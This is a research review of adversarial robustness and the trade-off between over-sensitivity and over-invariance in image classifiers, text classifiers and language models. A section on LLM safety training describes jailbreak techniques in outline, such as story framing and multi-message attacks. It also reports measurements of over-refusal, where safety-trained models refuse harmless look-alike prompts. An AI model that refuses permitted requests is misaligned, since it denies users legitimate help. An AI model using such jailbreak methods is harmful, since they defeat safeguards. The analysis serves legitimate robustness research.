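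For the ordinary networks, this failure overlaps with the familiar kind of adversarial example. Measured from the terrier instead of the goose, the final picture is a terrier with small changes that make the network answer "goose". For ResNet-50, the largest of those changes averages about 12/255. The robust networks' final pictures are far outside the training radius from both the goose and the terrier, so the networks' answers don't conflict with their training.

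Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that a continuous region of high confidence connects the pictures found by level set traversal to the source picture. Along a straight line from the goose to the final picture, the network's confidence in "goose" stays high almost throughout. By contrast, when an ordinary attack makes the network classify a goose as a terrier, confidence in "terrier" falls nearly to zero on the way from the attacked picture to a real terrier.

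### How large is the region?

To estimate the size of this region, they formed triangles with a source picture and two of its final pictures as the corners. Each point in a triangle is a blend of the three corner pictures. They measured confidence in the source class at 66 evenly spaced points in each triangle. The last two columns below show the share of each triangle where confidence is no more than 0.1 or 0.3 below the source picture's.

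| Network | Confidence on source picture | Average along straight paths | Average over triangles | Share within 0.1 | Share within 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 51% | 54% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 79% | 88% |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 67% | 73% |
| DeiT-S, adversarial training | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 43% | 76% |

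Adversarial training raised ResNet-50's average confidence over the triangles from 0.56 to 0.83, even though it lowered confidence on the source pictures. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training "demonstrably exacerbates under-sensitivity", their term for over-invariance. DeiT-S showed the opposite effect on most measures. Its average confidence over the triangles fell from 0.68 to 0.59, and only the share within 0.3 rose slightly. Different research groups trained the two robust networks, using different methods, so architecture may not explain the contrast.

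The ResNet-50 comparison has a further complication, which is that the corners of the triangles differ between the two networks. The robust network's final pictures lie further from their targets and may contain more of the goose, which would justify some of its confidence. Another experiment by Balasubramanian and colleagues helps to judge how much this matters. They stopped the search early on the ordinary ResNet-50, which left its final pictures further from the targets:

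| Rounds | Root-mean-square difference from target | LPIPS | Average confidence over triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.141 | 0.288 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 0.052 | 0.064 | 0.70 |
| 300 | 0.019 | 0.011 | 0.61 |
| 400 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.56 |

The same network scores between 0.56 and 0.91, depending on how far the search gets. At the robust network's distance from the targets, the ordinary network would score about 0.64 if we measure distance by root-mean-square difference and about 0.70 if we use LPIPS. The robust network's 0.83 is still higher, so adversarial training probably did enlarge the region here, but by a third to a half less than the original comparison suggests.

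The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret for the same reason. Three robust networks had an average confidence of 0.79 to 0.89 over the triangles, compared with 0.86 for an ordinary network. For all three, this average was higher than their confidence on the unmodified source pictures. But their final pictures were five to six times as far from the targets as the ordinary network's, and their LPIPS distances were 0.07 to 0.09, compared with 0.001.

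*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) uses a simpler search with no target picture. The search adjusts a picture to keep the network confident in the correct label, while keeping the picture at least a chosen ℓ2 distance from the original. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network gave every altered picture the same label as the original, with confidence close to 1. In a pilot study with five people, human recognition fell from 88% at a distance of 2.5 to 8% at a distance of 16, where people chose "cannot tell" in 83% of cases.

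An adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy also kept its answer every time. This result gives no sign that adversarial training helped, but it can't show harm either, because the ordinary network's failure rate was already 100%. The people in the pilot saw only pictures made with the ordinary network, so the robust network's pictures may have been easier to recognise. Most of the altered pictures turned into coloured noise instead of another class, so Tramèr and colleagues' definition would exclude them as garbage.

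### Does reducing the largest response shrink the others?

Balasubramanian and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for a trade-off. Suppose a network computes Ax, where x is a list of d pixel values and A is an invertible matrix with d rows and d columns. Changing the input by v then changes the output by Av. The singular values of A are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks changes along d perpendicular directions. If σ_max is the largest and σ_min the smallest, then for every change v

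σ_min ‖v‖ ≤ ‖Av‖ ≤ σ_max ‖v‖

where ‖·‖ is ℓ2 size. An attacker who wants a small change to have a large effect uses the direction that belongs to σ_max. Someone who wants to change the input a lot with little effect uses the direction that belongs to σ_min.

The condition number of the matrix is κ = σ_max/σ_min. Suppose κ is 1,000 and training brings σ_max down to 1. Then σ_min is 0.001, and a change of size 10 in the corresponding direction moves the output by only 0.01. Raising σ_min to 1 with κ unchanged would fix this, but it would push σ_max up to 1,000 and make the network extremely sensitive.

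This compromise is "inescapable", as they call it, only if κ stays large. Training could instead lower κ by reducing the largest response and leaving the smallest unchanged. In the linear example from Jacobsen and colleagues, lowering the larger factor from 10 to 1 while the smaller one stays at 0.1 reduces κ from 100 to 10. The argument therefore shows that limiting the largest response needn't remove over-invariance, and can make it worse if all the responses shrink together. Experiments are needed to show whether training shrinks them together.

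A useful classifier also has to ignore most changes to an image, so a tiny singular value is a fault only if the ignored directions include changes that alter the true label.

### Evidence of better features

Some experiments suggest that adversarial training helps networks respond to the right things. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) took two unrelated pictures and adjusted the first until its representation, the list of activations in a network's second-to-last layer, nearly matched the second's.

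With an ordinary ResNet-50, the adjusted picture still looked like the first one, so the network had almost the same internal representation for two pictures that people would easily tell apart. The adjusted picture came to look like the second one when the ResNet-50 was adversarially trained, even if the second picture came from a class absent from the training data or the search started from noise.

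Engstrom and colleagues then limited how far the first picture could move. Small changes were enough to match the ordinary network's representation, but matching the robust network's required changes much larger than its training radius. Training within a small radius had therefore changed the network's behaviour well beyond that radius. The metamer study by Feather and colleagues is consistent with this, since people more easily recognised pictures that matched a network's activations when the network had been adversarially trained.

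Attacks on robust networks also affect people more than attacks on non-robust networks do. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used ResNet-50 networks to design changes to photographs of animals. Online participants saw each altered picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine categories. The changes had an ℓ2 size of up to 30, or about 20/255 per value if spread evenly over the 150,528 values.

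Changes designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Changes of size 30 designed with a network adversarially trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3 led people to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the changes targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a real picture of the target category had no such effect at this size. Results were similar for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

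Gaziv and colleagues chose 30 as their upper limit because people's answers stay stable under random changes of that size. Their results show that such a test can greatly overestimate the label-change distance, because random noise rarely moves a picture towards another class, whereas following a robust network's gradient often does. Checking a perturbation set by showing people noisy pictures could therefore miss the perturbations that change the label.

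The results also show that robust networks respond to some changes in class. The changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as much as a robust network's, so the network was more sensitive than people in these directions. But the method follows the network's gradient, so it finds only changes to which the network responds. Level set traversal avoids the gradient and finds changes to which the network doesn't respond, so the same network can do well on one test and fail the other.

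### Good features and over-invariant decisions

A network can keep information in its representation without using it for its answer. The last layer of a typical classifier computes each class score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. In a ResNet-50 with nine classes, that layer computes nine scores from 2,048 numbers, so at least 2,039 independent directions in the representation have no effect on any score. Changing one animal into another could alter the representation considerably and still leave the answer the same, if the alteration lay mostly in those directions.

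In the two-feature model of Tramèr and colleagues, x₁ determines the true label and x₂ only correlates with it. A network could store both features, and one could then recover them perfectly from its representation. But if the last layer gives all its weight to x₂, the network is as over-invariant as one that never stored x₁.

*Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (2020) describes a similar separation in real networks, in which a robust network can retain information about the input while making it inaccessible to the classifier. The paper notes that in CIFAR-10 the colour green is strongly correlated with the class "frog". Small changes to every pixel would leave an image green, but being green doesn't make an animal a frog, so the colour is a plausible example of an overly robust feature in photographs.

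This explains why Engstrom and colleagues and Balasubramanian and colleagues reached such different conclusions about robust ResNet-50s. Engstrom and colleagues required the whole internal representation to match, while the level set traversal used by Balasubramanian and colleagues required only confidence in one class to stay high. Many more pictures satisfy this weaker condition, including some that show a different object.

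### Where robust networks draw the line between classes

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared the decisions of robust networks with those of people. They took four ImageNet classifiers trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 and searched for pictures on which two of them disagreed, such as one that the first confidently classified as a lion and the second as a race car. Using an image generator trained on photographs kept the pictures from turning into noise. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judgements for each of 1,008 pictures.

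The four networks agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed to make them disagree with another network. A person's choice matched the majority answer of other people 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed on a picture, the networks agreed with them only about 50% of the time.

The design guaranteed an average of 50% over the four networks, because on every picture exactly one of the two networks agrees with a given person. One network could still have done much better than the others. Reznik and colleagues calculate that a network whose judgements matched people's would have scored about 86% to 88%, and none scored close to that.

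The results for 17 other robust networks are more informative, because these networks were not used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, which is well above chance but below the 81.3% agreement between two people.

The test included no ordinary networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training caused the gap or narrowed it. Earlier work by Golan and colleagues on digits and CIFAR-10 suggests that adversarial training narrows the gap, because people tended to agree with the robust network on pictures that it and an ordinary network classified differently. The new pictures also weren't made by altering originals, so the test can't show whether a network that labels a race car "lion" has failed to respond to an important change or responded too strongly to an unimportant one.

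Reznik and colleagues attribute the disagreement to training that doesn't directly constrain the networks outside the training radius. If so, a network may perform better within that radius without agreeing more with people beyond it. Among the 17 networks, they found no significant correlation between robust accuracy and agreement with people, though with so few networks, only a fairly strong correlation would have been significant.

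## Does the same trade-off appear in text classifiers and language models?

Training a text classifier to ignore synonym substitutions can make it miss changes of meaning, although this doesn't happen with every training method or every kind of edit. Language models trained to refuse harmful requests even under attack often also start refusing harmless ones, but only part of that problem resembles over-invariance.

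### Perturbation sets for text

An attacker can't shift every word of a sentence slightly, as one can with pixels, so designers usually build perturbation sets for text from edits:

- Synonym swaps replace words with similar ones, as in the film reviews of Jia and colleagues.
- Character edits introduce typos or change capital letters.
- Paraphrases reword the whole text.
- Suffixes add a string of words or word fragments at the end.

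A designer can also perturb embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a network converts words, by drawing a norm ball around them and searching it with gradients, as with images. *MixAT* (2025), which tests several of these sets on language models, notes that most points in such a ball don't correspond to any actual text.

Changing a single word in a text can reverse its true label. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) gives an example from the task of classifying whether two questions are duplicates. One question is "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" and the other is "What's the main difference between digital and analog?" BERT, a widely used text network, classified them as duplicates with 92.2% confidence. Replacing "digital" with "digitized" in the first question barely affects its meaning, but it changed BERT's prediction to "not duplicates".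 Replacing "difference" with "sameness" reverses the meaning, but BERT still predicted "duplicates", with 97.6% confidence.

The edit to "digitized" gives a sensitivity-based adversarial example, and the edit to "sameness" gives an invariance-based one. Both change one word, so a limit on the number of changed words can't allow one and exclude the other. Adding a negation, such as changing "I can do it" to "I can't do it", is just as small an edit. Even restricting edits to synonyms isn't entirely safe, since "race" and "competition" are synonyms in some sentences but not in "the whole race of human kind".

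### Answers that survive a changed question

Text networks can be over-invariant without any adversarial training. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, studied networks that answer a question from a short passage, or reply that the passage doesn't contain the answer. In one passage, Spanish soldiers attack Fort Caroline and rename it San Mateo. BERT gave "San Mateo" a 98% probability of being the answer to "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?" When the researchers replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer" in the question, the probability rose to 99%.

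Their attack replaces names in the question with other names of the same type, or words with others of the same part of speech. It keeps the most promising versions, alters them again, and stops when the original answer is more probable than it was at the start. Swapping names succeeded on 54.7% of the questions that BERT had tried to answer, and swapping other words succeeded on up to 95%. But some altered questions made no sense or still had the same answer. When the researchers inspected successful attacks by hand, they judged 84% of the name swaps and 51% of the other swaps valid. Counting only valid swaps, each attack exposes a real error on a little under half of the questions.

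Welbl and colleagues then trained BERT on altered questions labelled "no answer". Training on random alterations reduced the success rate of name swaps from 54.7% to 18.9%, while training on alterations found by the attack reduced it to 28.3%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 73%. However, random alterations lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 70.1% to 66.1%, so the network may simply have learned to predict "no answer" more often.

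Another of their experiments shows how training data can lead a network to ignore the question. In the training passages for numerical questions, only one number could be the answer, so a network could find it without using the rest of the question. On test passages with several candidate numbers, BERT scored 48.0 on F1, a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words. It scored 80.5 when the training and test passages were of the same kind. Adding altered questions to the biased training data raised the score from 48.0 to 58.9. Being the only number in the passage is an overly robust feature here, because almost no change to the question affects it.

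### Training against synonym swaps

Chen, Ji and Evans tested whether training on harmless edits makes a network more likely to miss important ones. They used QQP, where a network decides whether two questions are duplicates, and MNLI, where it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their synonym attack could replace every word, while their antonym attack could replace only one. An antonym attack succeeds if the network keeps its answer.

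They compared two existing training methods. SAFER replaces words with randomly chosen synonyms throughout training, and A2T searches for the synonym swaps that do the most damage. The last row of the table shows their own method. Each cell gives the percentage success rates of the synonym and antonym attacks, in that order. RoBERTa is a later variant of BERT.

| Training | BERT, MNLI | RoBERTa, MNLI | BERT, QQP | RoBERTa, QQP |
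|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6 / 57.5 | 30.9 / 55.9 | 21.2 / 44.9 | 18.9 / 40.5 |
| A2T | 21.7 / 56.5 | 19.8 / 56.8 | 14.7 / 36.3 | 13.0 / 42.4 |
| SAFER | 10.6 / 63.3 | 10.0 / 67.2 | 4.8 / 50.1 | 4.9 / 46.1 |
| Balanced | 25.7 / 34.3 | 27.5 / 33.0 | 15.7 / 16.2 | 16.9 / 13.0 |

SAFER gives by far the best protection against synonym swaps, but it raises the success rate of antonym attacks by 5 to 11 points in every column. A2T doesn't show the same trade-off. It makes antonym attacks slightly more successful in two columns and less successful in the other two, by nearly nine points for BERT on QQP. The trade-off appears with the method that makes networks most robust to synonyms, but milder training can avoid it. It also depends on the type of edit, since SAFER makes networks worse on QQP when negations are added or removed, but has no significant effect on MNLI.

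Their remedy, Balanced Adversarial Training, adds a contrastive loss. This loss acts on a network's internal representations, pulling those of similar inputs together and pushing those of different inputs apart. For a text x, a version s with synonyms and a version a with an antonym, the variant in the table adds a penalty proportional to

max(0, d(x, s) − d(x, a) + m)

where d is the distance between two representations, from 0 to 1, and m is a margin, which worked best near 1. If the synonym version is at distance 0.3 and the antonym version at 0.2, the distances are in the wrong order and the penalty is 1.1. Moving the versions to 0.1 and 0.8 reduces it to 0.3.

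The method greatly reduces antonym errors while barely lowering ordinary accuracy, but it loses much of SAFER's protection against synonyms. Joint training on digits led to a similar compromise. The antonym results may also look better than they are, because nobody checked whether each antonym changed the true label. In an example from Chen, Ji and Evans, a speaker praises the weather and then suggests going out. Replacing "great" with "bad" leaves the suggestion in place, so the true label stays the same. A network that changed its answer whenever a word was replaced with an antonym would score perfectly on this attack and still be wrong about such sentences.

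### Refusal as a classification decision

A large language model that refuses or complies with a request is choosing between two classes. A jailbreak is a harmful request reworded so that the model complies, for example by presenting it as part of a story. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes this as a failure of invariance, because the intent stays the same while the model's decision changes. Adversarial training builds a perturbation set around each harmful request and trains the model to refuse every version in the set.

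The corresponding invariance error is to keep refusing after an edit has made the request harmless. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) includes example prompts about how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, which differ in one word. Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal and often measure it with XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that look risky.

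Three studies measured the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that Meta's open-weight Llama3-8B answered before and after adversarial training. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) searches a ball around the embeddings, and latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the model's internal activations. The last column covers training on reworded requests alone.

| Study | Before | CAT | LAT | Reworded requests |
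|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MixAT* | 98.0 | 48.4 | 63.6 | 84.4 |
| Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* | 66.0 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 53.6 |
| Yu and colleagues | 97.2 | 96.6 | 98.0 | not tested |

In the first two studies, CAT lowers compliance by 50 and 20 points, while training on reworded requests lowers it by only 14 and 12. Yu and colleagues found almost no loss. They added 150 XSTest prompts with helpful answers to their training mix of 10,000 requests, and tested on other prompts from the same collection. This can't fully explain their result, because they took their LAT model ready-made from another team. The other two studies also tested a published LAT model, apparently the same one, and its scores across the three studies were 98.0%, 63.6% and 44.4%. The studies must therefore measure compliance very differently, so only comparisons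 within a study are reliable.

Yu and colleagues made such a comparison on Mistral-7B, another open-weight model. Their own method, ReFAT, first computes the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. During training it removes this difference from the activations for harmful requests, so the model has to recognise them by other signs. Compliance with XSTest prompts fell from 92.4% to 88.4% with ReFAT, and by the same amount when they trained on refusals without any perturbation. CAT, which perturbs embeddings, lowered it to 83.6%. In this test, which had only 100 prompts, perturbing activations didn't add to over-refusal, but perturbing embeddings may have.

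One explanation for the losses under CAT is the size of the embedding ball. Hu and colleagues set its radius to infinity and limited the attack only by its number of steps. In principle, the set around a request for a bomb then contains the embeddings of every prompt of the same length, including harmless ones, so a model that refused everything in the set would refuse them all. In practice, the attack explores little of the set, and an extra loss keeps the model's answers to ordinary conversations close to the original ones.

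Adding realistic versions of harmful requests seems to cause much less over-refusal. Hu and colleagues used a text generator to write prompts likely to lead to a given harmful answer, and trained on these together with embedding perturbations. Increasing the number of these prompts from one to 16 per harmful behaviour reduced the success rate of their strongest attack from 54% to 22%, while compliance on XSTest stayed at around 40%. A more robust model can also refuse less. On Zephyr-7B, *MixAT*, which combines paraphrases with embedding perturbations, had 74% compliance, compared with 50% for CAT alone. At least one attack succeeded on 15% of harmful requests with *MixAT*, compared with 67.5% with CAT.

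### An unbalanced training mix

Over-refusal can also appear when the training data contain many harmful requests and few harmless ones that resemble them. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) separated some of these effects on Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They trained it to scramble its internal representations of harmful exchanges, without searching for a worst-case perturbation, and added one component of the training at a time. The attack in the table spreads a harmful request over several messages. The last three columns show the percentage of harmless prompts refused on three test sets.

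| Training | Attack success | XSTest | OR-Bench | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| Single harmful requests | 63.0 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 14.7 |
| Adding harmful conversations | 15.5 | 20.4 | 34.0 | 43.7 |
| Adding harmless look-alikes | 15.5 | 18.0 | 6.3 | 25.0 |
| Adding a separation loss | 17.5 | 10.4 | 5.3 | 15.0 |

The harmful conversations provide most of the protection and cause most of the over-refusal. Adding 500 harmless look-alikes removes much of the over-refusal without making the attack more successful. Over-refusal falls most on OR-Bench, which comes from the same source as the look-alikes, and falls little on XSTest, whose prompts are handwritten. The separation loss then pushes the representations of harmful exchanges away from those of harmless look-alikes, much as the contrastive loss does with antonyms. Adding more look-alikes instead worked less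 well because it made attacks much more successful.

The mix of training data matters for other models too. *Circuit breakers*, a published defence of the same type, included XSTest prompts in its training data. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) repeated the training without those prompts and found that compliance with them fell slightly for a Llama model but drastically for a Mistral model, which had learned to produce gibberish as a defence.

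Over-refusal can persist even when the training data include look-alikes with correct labels. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain this with gradients. For a harmless look-alike, let r be the gradient of the loss when the target is a refusal, and h the gradient when the target is a helpful answer. Let g be the average gradient on harmful requests. A small training step of size η on the harmful requests changes the model's preference for refusing the look-alike, measured as a difference in log-probabilities, by about

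η × (r − h) · g

The product is positive if g points more in the direction of r than of h, as it did on Llama-2-7B. Gradients from different harmful requests were also similar, so their effects add up, while gradients from look-alikes were more varied. The harmful requests can therefore outweigh the look-alikes even though every label is correct. This is a failure of the training process, whereas a perturbation set that is too large creates a conflict in the objective itself.

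### Where the analogy breaks down

Hu and colleagues point out that an image classifier must keep its label throughout the perturbation set, whereas a language model must avoid harmful output whatever the prompt. For the language model, it therefore doesn't matter whether an altered prompt keeps its meaning. Their loss has one part that makes a harmful answer less likely and another that makes a refusal more likely. The first part is appropriate even if the perturbation has turned a request for a bomb into one for a cake, since a harmful answer would be wrong for either request. The second part copies the label "refuse" to the altered prompt, so it can teach over-invariance, just as image training can when it copies the original picture's label.

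These methods also perturb only harmful requests, whereas image classifiers usually train on perturbation sets around examples of every class. Consistency training can avoid this imbalance. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) train a model to answer a request surrounded by irrelevant text the same way it answered the plain request. The target depends on the request, so the same method could teach a model to refuse harmful requests inside a story and answer harmless ones. In their experiments, it made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to jailbreaks.

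Some over-refusal looks more like excessive sensitivity than excessive invariance. *CHASE* (2026) trained a model against attacks that another model had learned to write. The defended model answered more than 60% of the harmless prompts in factual categories but refused more than 70% of those involving figurative language, fictional characters' privacy, or a game or story setting. Attacks often use such settings, so the model seems to have learned to treat them as a sign of harm. If a model refuses a harmless question only when it is put in a story, the model has reacted to an irrelevant change. But if the prompt was made by replacing the harmful part of a request already set in a story, the same refusal is an invariance error. XSTest and similar collections don't include original prompts for comparison, so a refusal rate alone can't distinguish the two errors.

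Comparisons between finished models show no consistent trade-off between the two errors. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. In *aiXamine* (2026), Gemini 3 and several other models answered most harmless prompts on all four over-refusal tests, while Claude 3.5 and an open-weight model with 120 billion parameters did much worse on OR-Bench. These models differ in far more than adversarial training, so the comparisons can't isolate its effect on any one model, but they show that a model can refuse many harmless requests without being safer.

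## Does robustness to one kind of change weaken robustness to another?

Designers usually build a perturbation set from a single kind of change, such as pixel noise within one norm ball, but an attacker can choose among many kinds. Training against one kind sometimes increases robustness to another and sometimes reduces it. Training on several kinds at once protects best against all of them together, but it usually protects less against each one than training on that kind alone.

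### A task where two kinds of robustness exclude each other

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that a conflict between robustness to different kinds of change can be unavoidable. It uses the classification problem of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. An ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 0.04 can reverse the average of the weak features but not the strong feature, so a classifier robust to this attacker must rely on the strong feature.

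An ℓ1 attacker with a radius of 2 has the opposite effect. It can reverse the strong feature by applying the whole perturbation to it, so a classifier that uses only that feature is always wrong. The weak features typically add up to about 200 in size, so a change of 2 hardly matters, and a classifier that averages them is still right about 98% of the time.

The theorem covers every possible classifier. Its accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and its accuracy under the ℓ1 attack average at most 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. The proof compares two attacked examples:

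1. Take an example labelled +1 and let the ℓ∞ attacker lower each weak feature by 0.04. The strong feature still looks like that of a +1 example, but the weak features now look like those of a −1 example.
2. Take an example labelled −1 and let the ℓ1 attacker reverse the strong feature. Again the strong feature looks like +1 and the weak features look like −1.

The two procedures produce the same distribution of inputs, so any answer that is right for the first is wrong for the second. But an oracle gives each input only one label, so one of the two attacks must have changed the true label. The theorem therefore shows that two perturbation sets can each look small in their own norm and still assign opposite labels to the same input. It doesn't show that two harmless kinds of change can conflict.

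Rotations and shifts can hide the strong feature instead of reversing it. To model this, Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid, like pixels, and let the strong feature vary a little around the label. They use the attack from Engstrom and colleagues, in which shifts of up to three pixels each way can move the strong feature to 49 positions. The weak features are interchangeable, so moving them reveals nothing, but each shift puts one of them where the strong feature used to be. In a +1 example, about seven of the 48 weak features that could be moved there will be below −1 by chance. The attacker can choose a shift that moves one of these seven there, making the input look like a −1 example.

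A classifier can resist this attack by ignoring all 49 positions and using the remaining weak features, but the ℓ∞ attacker can then fool it. If the strong feature can move to N positions, the average error under the two attacks is at least one half minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N.

### Results on digits and photographs

Tramèr and Boneh then trained real networks on several attacks at once. Their "avg" strategy trains on the result of every attack, while their "max" strategy trains only on the result with the highest loss. The table shows the percentage of MNIST digits classified correctly, with radii of 0.3 for ℓ∞, 10 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ2. The last column is the union accuracy, the percentage of digits classified correctly under all three kinds of attack.

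| Trained on | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| ℓ1 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| All three, "avg" | 76.7 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 49.9 |
| All three, "max" | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

If one network could match each specialist on its own attack, union accuracy could reach 71.8%. The best result is nearly 20 points lower.

The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10. With an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 and an ℓ1 radius of about 7.8, the "max" strategy reached 61.1% accuracy, compared with a possible 66.2%. Robustness transferred better from ℓ1 to ℓ∞ than from ℓ∞ to ℓ1. A network trained only on ℓ1 was right 53.4% of the time under ℓ∞ attack, while one trained only on ℓ∞ was right 16.4% of the time under ℓ1 attack.

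The CIFAR-10 networks trained on both norms had 100% training accuracy. Overlapping sets, as in the theorem, would have made some training examples impossible to fit, so they probably aren't the explanation. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised more because they couldn't learn features that resist both attacks. Yang and colleagues had found a similar gap between training and test results with a single norm.

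### Attacks that stop working during training

Gradient masking is another cause of the MNIST results. A network with masked gradients seems robust because its gradients don't help an attack find the harmful changes that still exist.

Tramèr and Boneh traced the problem to the first layer of the ℓ∞-trained network, where some filters output zero until a pixel's value exceeds 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are 0, so an ℓ∞ attacker limited to 0.3 can't activate these filters. An ℓ2 attacker can raise a few pixels well past 0.3, but the gradient through these filters is zero at the start, so PGD can't use it to find which pixels to raise. The network's accuracy was 78.1% under ℓ2 PGD but only 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which uses the network's predictions instead of its gradients.

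Networks trained on all three norms learned the same kind of filter. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used in training stopped working on them, which lowered their training loss, but the networks remained vulnerable to ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes. This masking can even satisfy the training objective better than real robustness does. The ℓ∞ network scored 78.1% against ℓ2 PGD, higher than the 74.7% of the network trained on that attack. But under the full range of ℓ2 attacks, the ℓ∞ network fell to 11.3%, while the ℓ2 network kept 71.8%.

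### Which kinds of robustness carry over?

Comparing results at only one radius per norm can mislead, because the comparison depends on how strong each attack is. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) therefore varied both the kind and the size of the changes. The study trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, each against one kind of attack up to a chosen size, and tested them with 32 attacks of five kinds. Three kinds used the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms. The fourth changed the numbers that JPEG compression uses to encode a picture. The fifth, elastic deformation, displaced the pixels smoothly, as if the picture were printed on rubber and stretched.

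Training on elastic deformations with a displacement limit of 4 or more pixels before smoothing generally raised accuracy against strong elastic attacks but lowered it against every other kind of attack. Training on ℓ2 balls gave slightly lower accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks than training on ℓ∞ balls did, but higher accuracy against all other attacks.

Kang and colleagues recommend testing each kind of attack over a range of sizes. The smallest should barely reduce accuracy when used in training, and the largest should either reduce it substantially or change images enough to confuse people. Some images may no longer show their original class at the largest sizes, so a lower score there isn't necessarily a fault.

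Even geometric changes differ from one another. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (Sun, Li and Lin, 2021) separates local distortions, which rearrange neighbouring pixels, from global ones such as rotations and shifts. The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10 over several attack strengths.

| Training | Pixel noise | Local distortions | Global transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.82 | 9.34 | 57.28 |
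| PGD on pixel noise | 70.24 | 72.29 | 18.94 |
| Local and global changes together | 12.11 | 83.63 | 40.96 |

PGD training greatly improved accuracy under local distortions but cut accuracy under global transformations by two thirds. Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern on MNIST and on Caltech-256, a set of larger photographs. To explain it, they mapped which pixels most affect each network's prediction. PGD-trained networks depended on relatively few pixels, mostly along an object's outline, while networks trained on rotations and shifts depended on many pixels spread across the image.

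The apparent harm from ℓ∞ training also depends on the test. Tramèr and Boneh tried every small rotation and shift in their grid, and their undefended CIFAR-10 network was already down to 5.9% accuracy. Their ℓ∞-trained network scored about 9%, so this stricter test showed no loss from ℓ∞ training.

*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), which compared 21 attacks by briefly training an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network on each, again showed robustness transferring mostly in one direction. Training on norm balls improved robustness to most "semantic" attacks, such as rotations or colour changes, while training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness within norm balls.

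A network can score well in one norm and still have a serious weakness in another. When *Auto-ART* (2026) judged ten RobustBench networks by their worst norm instead of by ℓ∞ alone, accuracy dropped by 23.5 points on average. For ℓ∞-trained networks, ℓ1 attacks were consistently the most damaging.

### Built-in invariance to shifts

Designers can also make a network ignore a change through its architecture, without training on altered pictures. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole picture, which makes them partly or fully invariant to shifts. Singla, Ge and colleagues found that shift invariance can make a network more sensitive to small pixel changes (*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, 2021).

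Their simplest example has two training pictures, one with a white dot on a grey background and the other with a black dot. Grey is 0, white is 1 and black is −1. When the dots are in the same place, the pictures are an ℓ2 distance of 2 apart, so a linear classifier can put its boundary a distance of 1 from each.

If the classifier must give the same answer wherever the dot appears, the best linear classifier weights every pixel equally. Its answer then depends only on the sum of the pixel values, which is 1 for the white dot and −1 for the black one. In a picture of 28 × 28 pixels, an attacker can bring the white dot's sum to 0 by lowering each of the 784 values by 1/784. This change has an ℓ2 size of 1/28, or about 0.036, and anything slightly larger makes the classifier label the picture "black dot" while people still see a white one. For a picture with d pixels, the distance to the boundary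 is 1/√d, so larger pictures are easier to attack.

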